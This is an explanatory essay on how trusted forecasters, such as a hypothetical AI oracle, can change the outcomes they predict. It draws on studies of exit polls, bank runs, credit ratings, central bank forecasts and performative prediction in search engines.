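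Rules about exit polls are often stricter. Morton and colleagues cite an older survey of 66 countries, in which 59 allowed exit polls and 41 of those prohibited publishing the results before voting ended. Their own study, which found an 11-point effect on turnout in French overseas territories, is unusually close to a test of an audience limit. Since a 2005 reform, the western territories have voted a day before the mainland. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in turnout there with the change in places where voters' access to the result had stayed the same.

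So taking a very credible forecast away from these voters appears to have greatly changed their behaviour. The reform also moved their vote from Sunday to Saturday, which may itself have affected turnout.

Results also leak despite bans on publication. During French elections, Belgian and Swiss media regularly publish exit polls that French media are not yet allowed to publish. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day in the presidential run-off with turnout in the first round and in earlier elections. Turnout fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points after the foreign media published the polls, and shortly afterwards the fall was greater near the Belgian border. This suggests that the leak was partly responsible, but turnout had followed similar trends in previous elections, so the evidence is weaker than that from the overseas reform.

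The 2017 study found no clear evidence that either candidate gained. It couldn't rule out a small shift towards the losing candidate, which might have narrowed the winning margin by about one point. Morton and colleagues found that voters tended to move towards the expected winner instead. Even if election officials knew that a leak would change votes, they would have trouble predicting the direction.

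Bans also leave some influential readers with access to polls. Research World's *Why free access to electoral polls is critical?* points out that political elites continue to commission private polls until the last minute, while the public sees none. This could give a poll more influence per reader, since a party that privately learns it is two points behind in one region can send its volunteers there, and a donor can move money to a closer race. A ban does stop millions of voters from reacting directly, and their combined influence may be greater. Whether the total slope falls depends on which effect is larger, and none of these studies measured that.

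### When a smaller audience does lower the slope

Restricting who reads the answer is most clearly enough when the remaining readers can't do much about the event. Suppose a small pension fund privately asks whether a share price will rise. It can buy some shares without moving the price much, whereas publishing the same forecast to every investor might cause the rise. The founder's case is less clear. If only she reads the forecast, her investors can't react to it, but a discouraging number could still make her work less or give up.

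The answer also has to stay private, and even a small risk of a leak can matter a great deal. Suppose the slope is 0.05 if only the intended readers see a forecast and 0.9 if the public does. With a 10% chance of a leak, the average slope is only 0.135, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that the actual slope is 0.9. People may also find a leaked secret forecast more convincing than an official one, in which case a leak would do more damage than publication.

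Readers' actions can reveal the forecast as well. If the minister calls an emergency meeting with the bank's directors, depositors can become alarmed without seeing the oracle's number. To keep the slope low, readers would have to avoid acting on the answer in ways others can see, which rules out many of the decisions they wanted it for.

Finally, the limit has to apply to everyone who receives the same forecast, even privately. If a million investors ask an oracle about the same company in separate conversations and get the same answer, the effect on the share price is about the same as if the oracle had published it.

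## When is a trusted oracle's influence large, and does the past evidence carry over?

Researchers have mostly measured the influence of forecasts that had few readers or little authority. Opponents of the skeptical view expect a trusted oracle to have many readers and a lot of authority, so they conclude that these measurements are a poor guide to its influence. Whether they are right depends on which parts of a forecast's influence come from the forecaster and which from the event being forecast.

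### Reach, weight, response and effect

A forecast changes an event only if it reaches people who can affect the event, they believe it, they act differently as a result, and their actions make a difference. As a rough model,

slope = reach × weight × response × effect.

Reach is the share of the relevant people who see the forecast. Weight is how far their belief moves when the forecast moves by one unit, and response is how much more likely they are to act when their belief moves by one unit. Effect is how much the event's probability would change if all the relevant people acted instead of none. The figures in the next table are illustrative.

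| Forecaster | Reach | Weight | Response | Effect | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little-read newsletter | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A widely trusted oracle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.648 |

News that would raise the event's probability by one point without feedback still raises it by about one point when the newsletter is the only forecaster. With the oracle, feedback increases the rise to 2.8 points.

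Because the factors multiply, a single one near zero makes the product small. For a weather forecast, that factor is the effect. Trust raises only the weight. The North Carolina teachers already believed their own expectations, so an oracle advising them could not exceed their slope of 0.08 by being more trustworthy.

Greater accuracy also buys less weight than one might expect. Suppose a sensible reader has an estimate of their own with a typical error of s, the oracle's typical error is e, and the two errors are unrelated. The best way to combine the estimates gives the oracle a weight of

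s² / (s² + e²).

If the oracle is as accurate as the reader, its weight is 0.5. If its error is half the reader's, its weight is 0.8, and if its error is a tenth of the reader's, its weight is 0.99. So an oracle far better than any human would have only about a quarter more influence than one twice as good as its readers. This is a good argument for the skeptics, as long as each reader decides without considering what the others will do.

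A prediction doesn't always need a large audience to have a large influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of work on performative prediction, uses two kinds of hospital model as examples. One estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital, and a high estimate can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

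Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of death with full treatment, and the doctors switch to comfort care whenever the model's estimate of that risk is above 90%. If the estimate is 95%, the patient almost certainly dies and the forecast looks very accurate. The forecast had a large influence even though only one medical team read it, because that team controlled the outcome.

### A bank run that nobody wants

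When many people have to act together to change an event, each has to guess what the others will do. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) used this to explain how a healthy bank can fail even when every depositor behaves sensibly.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in projects that return $1.50 per dollar if they run to completion, but only the original dollar if the bank stops them early. The bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays out $24, the remaining $76 grows to $114, and each of the other 80 gets about $1.43, which is more than the $1.20 they would get by withdrawing early. But if everyone withdraws, the bank owes $120 and has only $100. It can pay the first 83 people in the queue, and anyone who waited gets nothing.

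With these numbers, a depositor who doesn't need cash should wait if they expect fewer than half of all depositors to withdraw, and should withdraw if they expect more than half to. Both calm and panic are equilibria, because in either case nobody can do better by acting differently on their own.

Diamond and Dybvig suggest that the choice between the two could depend on almost anything that everyone can see, such as a run at another bank or "a negative government forecast". The forecast need not contain any information about the bank. A depositor who thinks it is wrong might still withdraw, because other depositors will probably believe it. The weight in the formula above reflects only what a reader believes about the bank, so it can understate the influence of a forecast that everyone knows everyone else has seen.

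Some experimental evidence supports this. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, ran laboratory markets with and without a credit rating agency. Ratings strongly affected where people invested. When investment affected how well firms did, the ratings worked mainly by changing people's beliefs about other investors, and less by changing their beliefs about the firms.

Banks and governments can prevent runs without interfering with the forecast. In the example, the bank could announce that it will stop paying once some share of depositors between 20% and 50% has withdrawn. Depositors who wait then know that enough money will be left, so they have no reason to join a run. This works less well when the bank can't predict how many people will need cash, because it may stop paying before all of them have withdrawn. Government deposit insurance avoids that problem. Depositors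 who trust the guarantee don't run, whatever they hear.

An oracle that announced a 90% chance of a run on a fully insured bank would therefore probably be wrong. This helps the skeptics, because a society can reduce an oracle's influence without restricting the oracle. But insurance usually has a limit, and the people with the largest deposits have the most reason to watch the forecast.

### How a more accurate forecast can bring back the panic

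Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine whether the run happens. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, argue that this is partly because such models assume everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is. In a *global game*, each person instead has a slightly different private estimate. A depositor with a slightly low estimate then can't be sure the others have low estimates too, and this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium.

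That result favours the skeptics, but a good public forecast can undo it. In the version of the model that Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, set out, a bank has strength θ and fails if the share of depositors who withdraw is greater than θ. A bank with a strength of 0.6, for example, survives unless more than 60% of them withdraw. Each depositor has a private estimate of θ with a standard error of σₓ, and everyone sees the same public forecast of θ, with a standard error of σ_z. There is a single equilibrium for every possible public forecast if and only if

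σₓ / σ_z² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

This condition covers equilibria in which people withdraw whenever their private estimate is below some cutoff. If the ratio is above 2.51, some public forecasts leave several outcomes possible.

The number 2.51 comes from comparing a line with a curve. Let z be the public forecast and t the failure threshold, so that banks weaker than t fail. If withdrawing from a doomed bank gains a depositor as much as withdrawing from a sound one costs, t has to satisfy

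Φ⁻¹(t) = (σₓ/σ_z²)(t − z),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The right-hand side is a straight line in t, with a slope of σₓ/σ_z². The left-hand side is a curve that is flattest at t = 0.5, where its slope is √(2π). A line no steeper than that can cross the curve only once, but a steeper line can cross it three times.

The next table applies the equation to depositors whose private estimates have a standard error of 0.5.

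| Error of the public forecast | σₓ/σ_z² | Banks fail below this strength if the forecast is 0.5 | Banks fail below this strength if the forecast is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.11, 0.50 or 0.89 | 0.96 |

A more accurate public forecast can make a bank's future harder to predict. Suppose the bank's true strength is 0.6. If the forecast has an error of 1, the bank survives whether the forecast is 0.5 or 0.4. If the error is 0.5, the bank survives a forecast of 0.5 but fails after a forecast of 0.4. If the error is 0.4 and the forecast is 0.5, the bank could survive or fail, depending on what depositors expect of one another.

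The table also shows that influence can be very large even when there is only one equilibrium. With a public error of 0.5, lowering the forecast by 0.1 raises the failure threshold by 0.27. From a worse forecast, each depositor learns that the bank is probably weaker and that every other depositor has just read the same bad news. Morris and Shin call the extra influence a *publicity multiplier*. In a similar game, they show that it is greatest just before several equilibria appear.

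Morris and Shin cite evidence from outside banking in Michael Chwe's study of television advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer during the Super Bowl than during smaller broadcasts, and those who pay the premium tend to sell things people want because others have them too, such as computers and beer. Battery sellers don't pay it. So if a million investors privately ask an oracle the same question, its influence may depend on whether they realise that the others are asking too.

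In this model the oracle forecasts only the bank's strength, which no announcement can change. An honest answer to this seemingly safe question could still decide whether the bank fails. Limiting oracles to questions whose answers don't depend on the announcement therefore protects the accuracy of those answers, but doesn't stop them from influencing other events through their readers.

Skeptics can reply that people's private information will improve along with the oracles. If depositors' private error fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while the public error was 0.4, the ratio would drop to 1.9 and there would again be one equilibrium. As private estimates become almost perfect, the bank's survival depends only on its true strength. Research that doesn't rely on the oracle therefore protects against self-fulfilling effects.

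Angeletos and Werning doubt that private information stays private. People trade on what they know, so their knowledge shows up in market prices, which everyone can see. In their main model, when private estimates become accurate enough, the public signal from prices improves so much that there are again several equilibria.

A trusted oracle might also discourage people from doing their own research. If the oracle's error stayed at 0.5 but depositors' private error rose from 0.5 to 0.8 as a result, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3.2. A panic would become possible again, even though the oracle was no more accurate. Nobody has measured these quantities for real depositors, so we can't use the model to identify which banks are in danger. But it does undermine the claim that extra accuracy can add only a little influence, because the calculation behind that claim assumed that readers ignore one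 another.

### Better ratings for the same borrowers

A credit rating forecasts how likely a borrower is to default, or how much lenders stand to lose, and it can affect what the borrower pays for a loan. But most comparisons of good and bad ratings can't isolate this influence. As *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating* points out, some downgraded firms are so fragile that they would have defaulted anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the downgrade.

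A change in Moody's rating scales in 2010 gave researchers a better test. The rating agency had long rated American local governments on a separate scale from companies and countries, and that year it moved them to the general scale. According to *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes*, the change raised the ratings of nearly 18,000 local governments by up to three notches, on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion. Moody's said it had not changed its opinion of their credit quality.

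Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared places that got upgrades with places whose ratings were already in line with the general scale. Upgraded governments paid about 0.4 percentage points less interest on new bonds, or $400,000 a year on a $100 million issue. They also issued about 22% more debt over the following three years. In the year of the change, local government employment grew about 6% more in the upgraded places and private employment about 3% more. As a check, Adelino and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' ratings from Standard & Poor's, which had not changed its scale.

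Total income also rose by about 10% more in the upgraded places, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% rise in private employment. The upgraded places may have differed from the others in a way the comparison missed. The effect on borrowing costs is easier to believe, since it has an obvious cause and the check using the other agency's ratings supports it.

*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* argues that the upgrades gave investors little new information about most bonds, because Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and published the conversion rules before applying them. On this reading, investors were reacting to the label itself. Labels also matter because regulations let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a better label is worth money to them even if they ignore the opinion behind it. Similarly, an oracle could gain influence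 without becoming more trusted if laws or contracts required people to act on its forecasts.

These results still don't give a slope, because a rating is a forecast of default and the studies measured borrowing and jobs instead. Cheaper loans make default less likely, but upgraded governments also borrowed more, which makes default more likely. The ratings clearly changed what people did, but it is much less clear whether they changed the chance of default.

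For companies, the link to default can be more direct. Some loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate if the borrower's rating falls, and in a 2002 survey by Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having contract terms that depended on their rating. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm with such a loan and a rating agency that cares only about accuracy. The model can have a "soft" equilibrium, in which high ratings keep interest low and the firm healthy, and a "tough" one, in which low ratings raise interest and help cause the default they predict. In the main numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the firm's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

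When there are several equilibria, a small piece of bad news can cause a sudden downgrade of several notches, or immediate default, even though every rating is accurate. Manso suggests that agencies should also care whether the firm survives, and that a fee from the firm would give them a reason to. The fee has to be small compared with the agency's interest in its reputation, or the agency will start to inflate its clients' ratings.

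In Manso's model, competition between forecasters can increase the influence of any one of them, although skeptics often expect it to dilute that influence. If the interest on a loan depends on the lowest rating from several agencies, only the equilibrium with the most defaults survives. This result depends on how the contract combines the ratings, since using the highest rating would select the equilibrium with the fewest defaults.

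### Do people follow central banks because they are accurate?

Central banks are probably the nearest thing to an official oracle in economics. Several publish inflation forecasts, and inflation depends partly on what people expect it to be. In *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, Hubert (2011) tested whether professional forecasters outside the bank revise their predictions after the bank publishes its forecasts. Hubert found that they did in Sweden, Britain and Japan, but found no evidence of it in Canada or Switzerland. A later version of the paper found an influence in all five countries.

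In the 2011 version, only Sweden's central bank forecast inflation better than private forecasters did, and the later version concluded that the banks' influence was not linked to their forecasting performance. Opponents of the skeptical view usually assume that an oracle's influence comes from its accuracy, but a central bank's forecast may influence people because it reveals what the bank knows or intends to do. For example, if the bank forecasts higher inflation than it wants, people may expect it to raise interest rates.

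An oracle doesn't set interest rates, so it would lack this kind of authority unless people thought that governments or large companies were following its advice. Its forecasts would then be clues to what those institutions would do, and people might follow them for the same reason they follow a central bank's. These studies also measure only how far the bank moves other people's forecasts, not how far the change in expectations moves inflation. They are therefore evidence about weight but not about the whole slope.

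### Forecasts that defeat themselves

When someone with Warren Buffett's reputation buys a share, others follow and the price rises before the company has earned anything extra, whereas investors hardly notice an ordinary fund manager's purchase. If the company's earnings later disappoint, the price falls back. Fundamentals correct the forecast in this case, as skeptics expect, although some people will have bought at the higher price. The correction helps less when the damage is permanent, as when a bank has already failed by the time an audit finds that its loans were sound.

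A respected forecaster can also make its own forecast fail. Suppose investment funds have enough money for ten projects, which will return 12%, 11% and so on down to 3%. The average return is 7.5%. A trusted oracle warns that returns will be poor, and investors withdraw half the money. If the funds can tell which projects are best, they keep the top five, and the average return rises to 10%. Something similar can happen whenever people compete for the same profits or the same space, as drivers do on the busy road.

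Such reactions rule out a second consistent forecast, which helps the skeptics, but the oracle's influence can still be large. In the example, a warning about returns changed the returns by a third.

Skeptics also expect an oracle to lose readers' trust when it is wrong, which would reduce its weight and therefore its slope. This would probably work for ordinary mistakes, but it works badly for forecasts that change outcomes, because a forecast that prevents what it predicts looks like an error and one that causes it looks like a success. A hospital that judged its models by their records alone might come to rely less on a model whose warnings prevented readmissions and more on one whose forecasts of death led doctors to stop treatment.

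### How much power does a popular system have?

Computer scientists have proposed a measure of influence that doesn't require a reaction curve. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, imagine a firm that could change its algorithm in various ways, and ask how much people's behaviour would change. The firm's *performative power* is

P = the maximum over actions a of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_a(u)].

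Here N is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_a(u) is what that person would do if the firm took action a. The firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause. Unlike the slope, it measures how far the firm could move people in total, so a steep curve over a tiny range gives the firm little power.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power gains little by steering people. If the firm only trains on past data, its average loss is at most 4LP above the lowest it could reach by steering, where P is the firm's power and L now measures how sensitive the loss is to what people do. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, L is at most 1, so a firm with a power of 0.01 could lower its average loss by at most 0.04 by steering. The theorem supports the skeptics when power is low, but P is an average. It could be small because the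 firm has complete control over one person in a hundred and none over the rest.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power in online search. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on searches where Google normally shows them, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The effect of position was larger when a search had more possible results.

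This is strong evidence that people follow a familiar system's ordering when little is at stake. Clicking on one result instead of another takes no more effort, and someone who dislikes the page can go back. The 42% is not an estimate of how many depositors would move their savings because of a forecast. The volunteers were also a small group who had agreed to install the extension. Still, people make many small decisions this way, without needing to be persuaded of anything.

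In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, competition between just two firms reduces each one's power to zero, because people who would change themselves to meet a firm's requirements can go to an equally good rival instead. This result concerns customers who leave when a firm asks too much of them. It applies less to people who believe a forecast, since readers have no particular reason to leave an oracle that influences them if its forecasts are accurate.

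In another of their models, which is closer to the case of several oracles, many firms share the users equally. Each tries to predict as well as it can, and none has much influence alone. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a stable point, which is the counterpart of a consistent forecast. If all the firms colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly and steer as one would.

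Suppose ten oracles each have a tenth of the readers and all make the same forecast about an event with a total slope of 0.648. If one oracle raises its forecast by ten points, the event's probability rises by about 0.65 points, so that oracle has little reason to exaggerate. If all ten raise their forecasts by ten points, the probability rises by about 6.5 points. Competition makes each oracle more honest but does not change their combined influence. Oracles that learn from similar data might also make similar forecasts without coordinating, in which case a reader would gain little safety by consulting three of them.

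Competing models reduce the combined influence only if they disagree, or if readers respond to disagreement by relying more on their own judgement. Skeptics may be right that models will usually disagree about next year's economy or the next election, as experts do. Models are most likely to agree when the evidence is good, which is also when readers have the best reason to believe them.

### Which of the old results carry over?

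A trusted oracle would change some of the four factors much more than others. It would not change how much one teacher can do for a child, so the North Carolina result should carry over fairly well. The experiments in which teachers didn't believe the list of promising pupils carry over badly, because teachers might believe an oracle with a good record.

When readers act independently, we can adjust the old slopes by multiplying them by the new weight and dividing by the old one. For instance, if Wisconsin's school staff gave the dropout scores a weight of 0.5, full trust would change the rough slope of −0.4 to −0.8, so the warnings would prevent more of the dropouts they predicted. No such adjustment works for a bank run. If a study found almost no reaction to a forecast few people trusted, we could not use it to predict what would happen once everyone expected everyone else to react.

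Software that acts for people could also change the response to a forecast. Many depositors who read a worrying forecast will wait a few days or do nothing. A program instructed to protect its owner's savings could move the money within seconds. Such software may not calm a panic, since language models began to follow trends in mixed laboratory markets, although those markets were designed to have strong feedback.

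Many questions, such as those about history, mathematics, distant stars or the meaning of a Latin passage, have answers that stay the same whatever anyone does with them. Even when a question is about the future, readers can usually do little about the event. The average slope over everything an oracle is asked is therefore likely to be very small.

An average over questions is the wrong measure if a few of them matter far more than the rest. Suppose an oracle answers 10,000 questions. For 9,990 of them, the slope is 0.01 and the stakes are $1,000 each. For the other ten, the slope is 0.65 and the stakes are $10 million each. The average slope is about 0.011, which is small. But if we multiply each slope by its stakes, the ten high-stakes questions account for 99.8% of the total.

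Nobody knows whether real questions look like this, and high stakes don't guarantee a steep slope. Governments and companies usually consult several advisers before an important decision, which lowers the weight they give to any one forecast. They also set up protections, such as deposit insurance, against the events they fear most. On the other hand, a powerful reader's actions have a large effect by definition, and an organisation that pays for an oracle's advice on a major decision presumably intends to use it.

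Fybish and Susnjak propose that developers rate a model separately on how strongly its predictions affect outcomes and on how serious the consequences would be. That seems better than one verdict for all oracles, but the rating has to cover the events that matter, not only the event the oracle was asked about. For example, a forecast can't make an earthquake more likely, but a trusted one could empty a city, so the number of deaths would depend on whether the warning came and whether people believed it.
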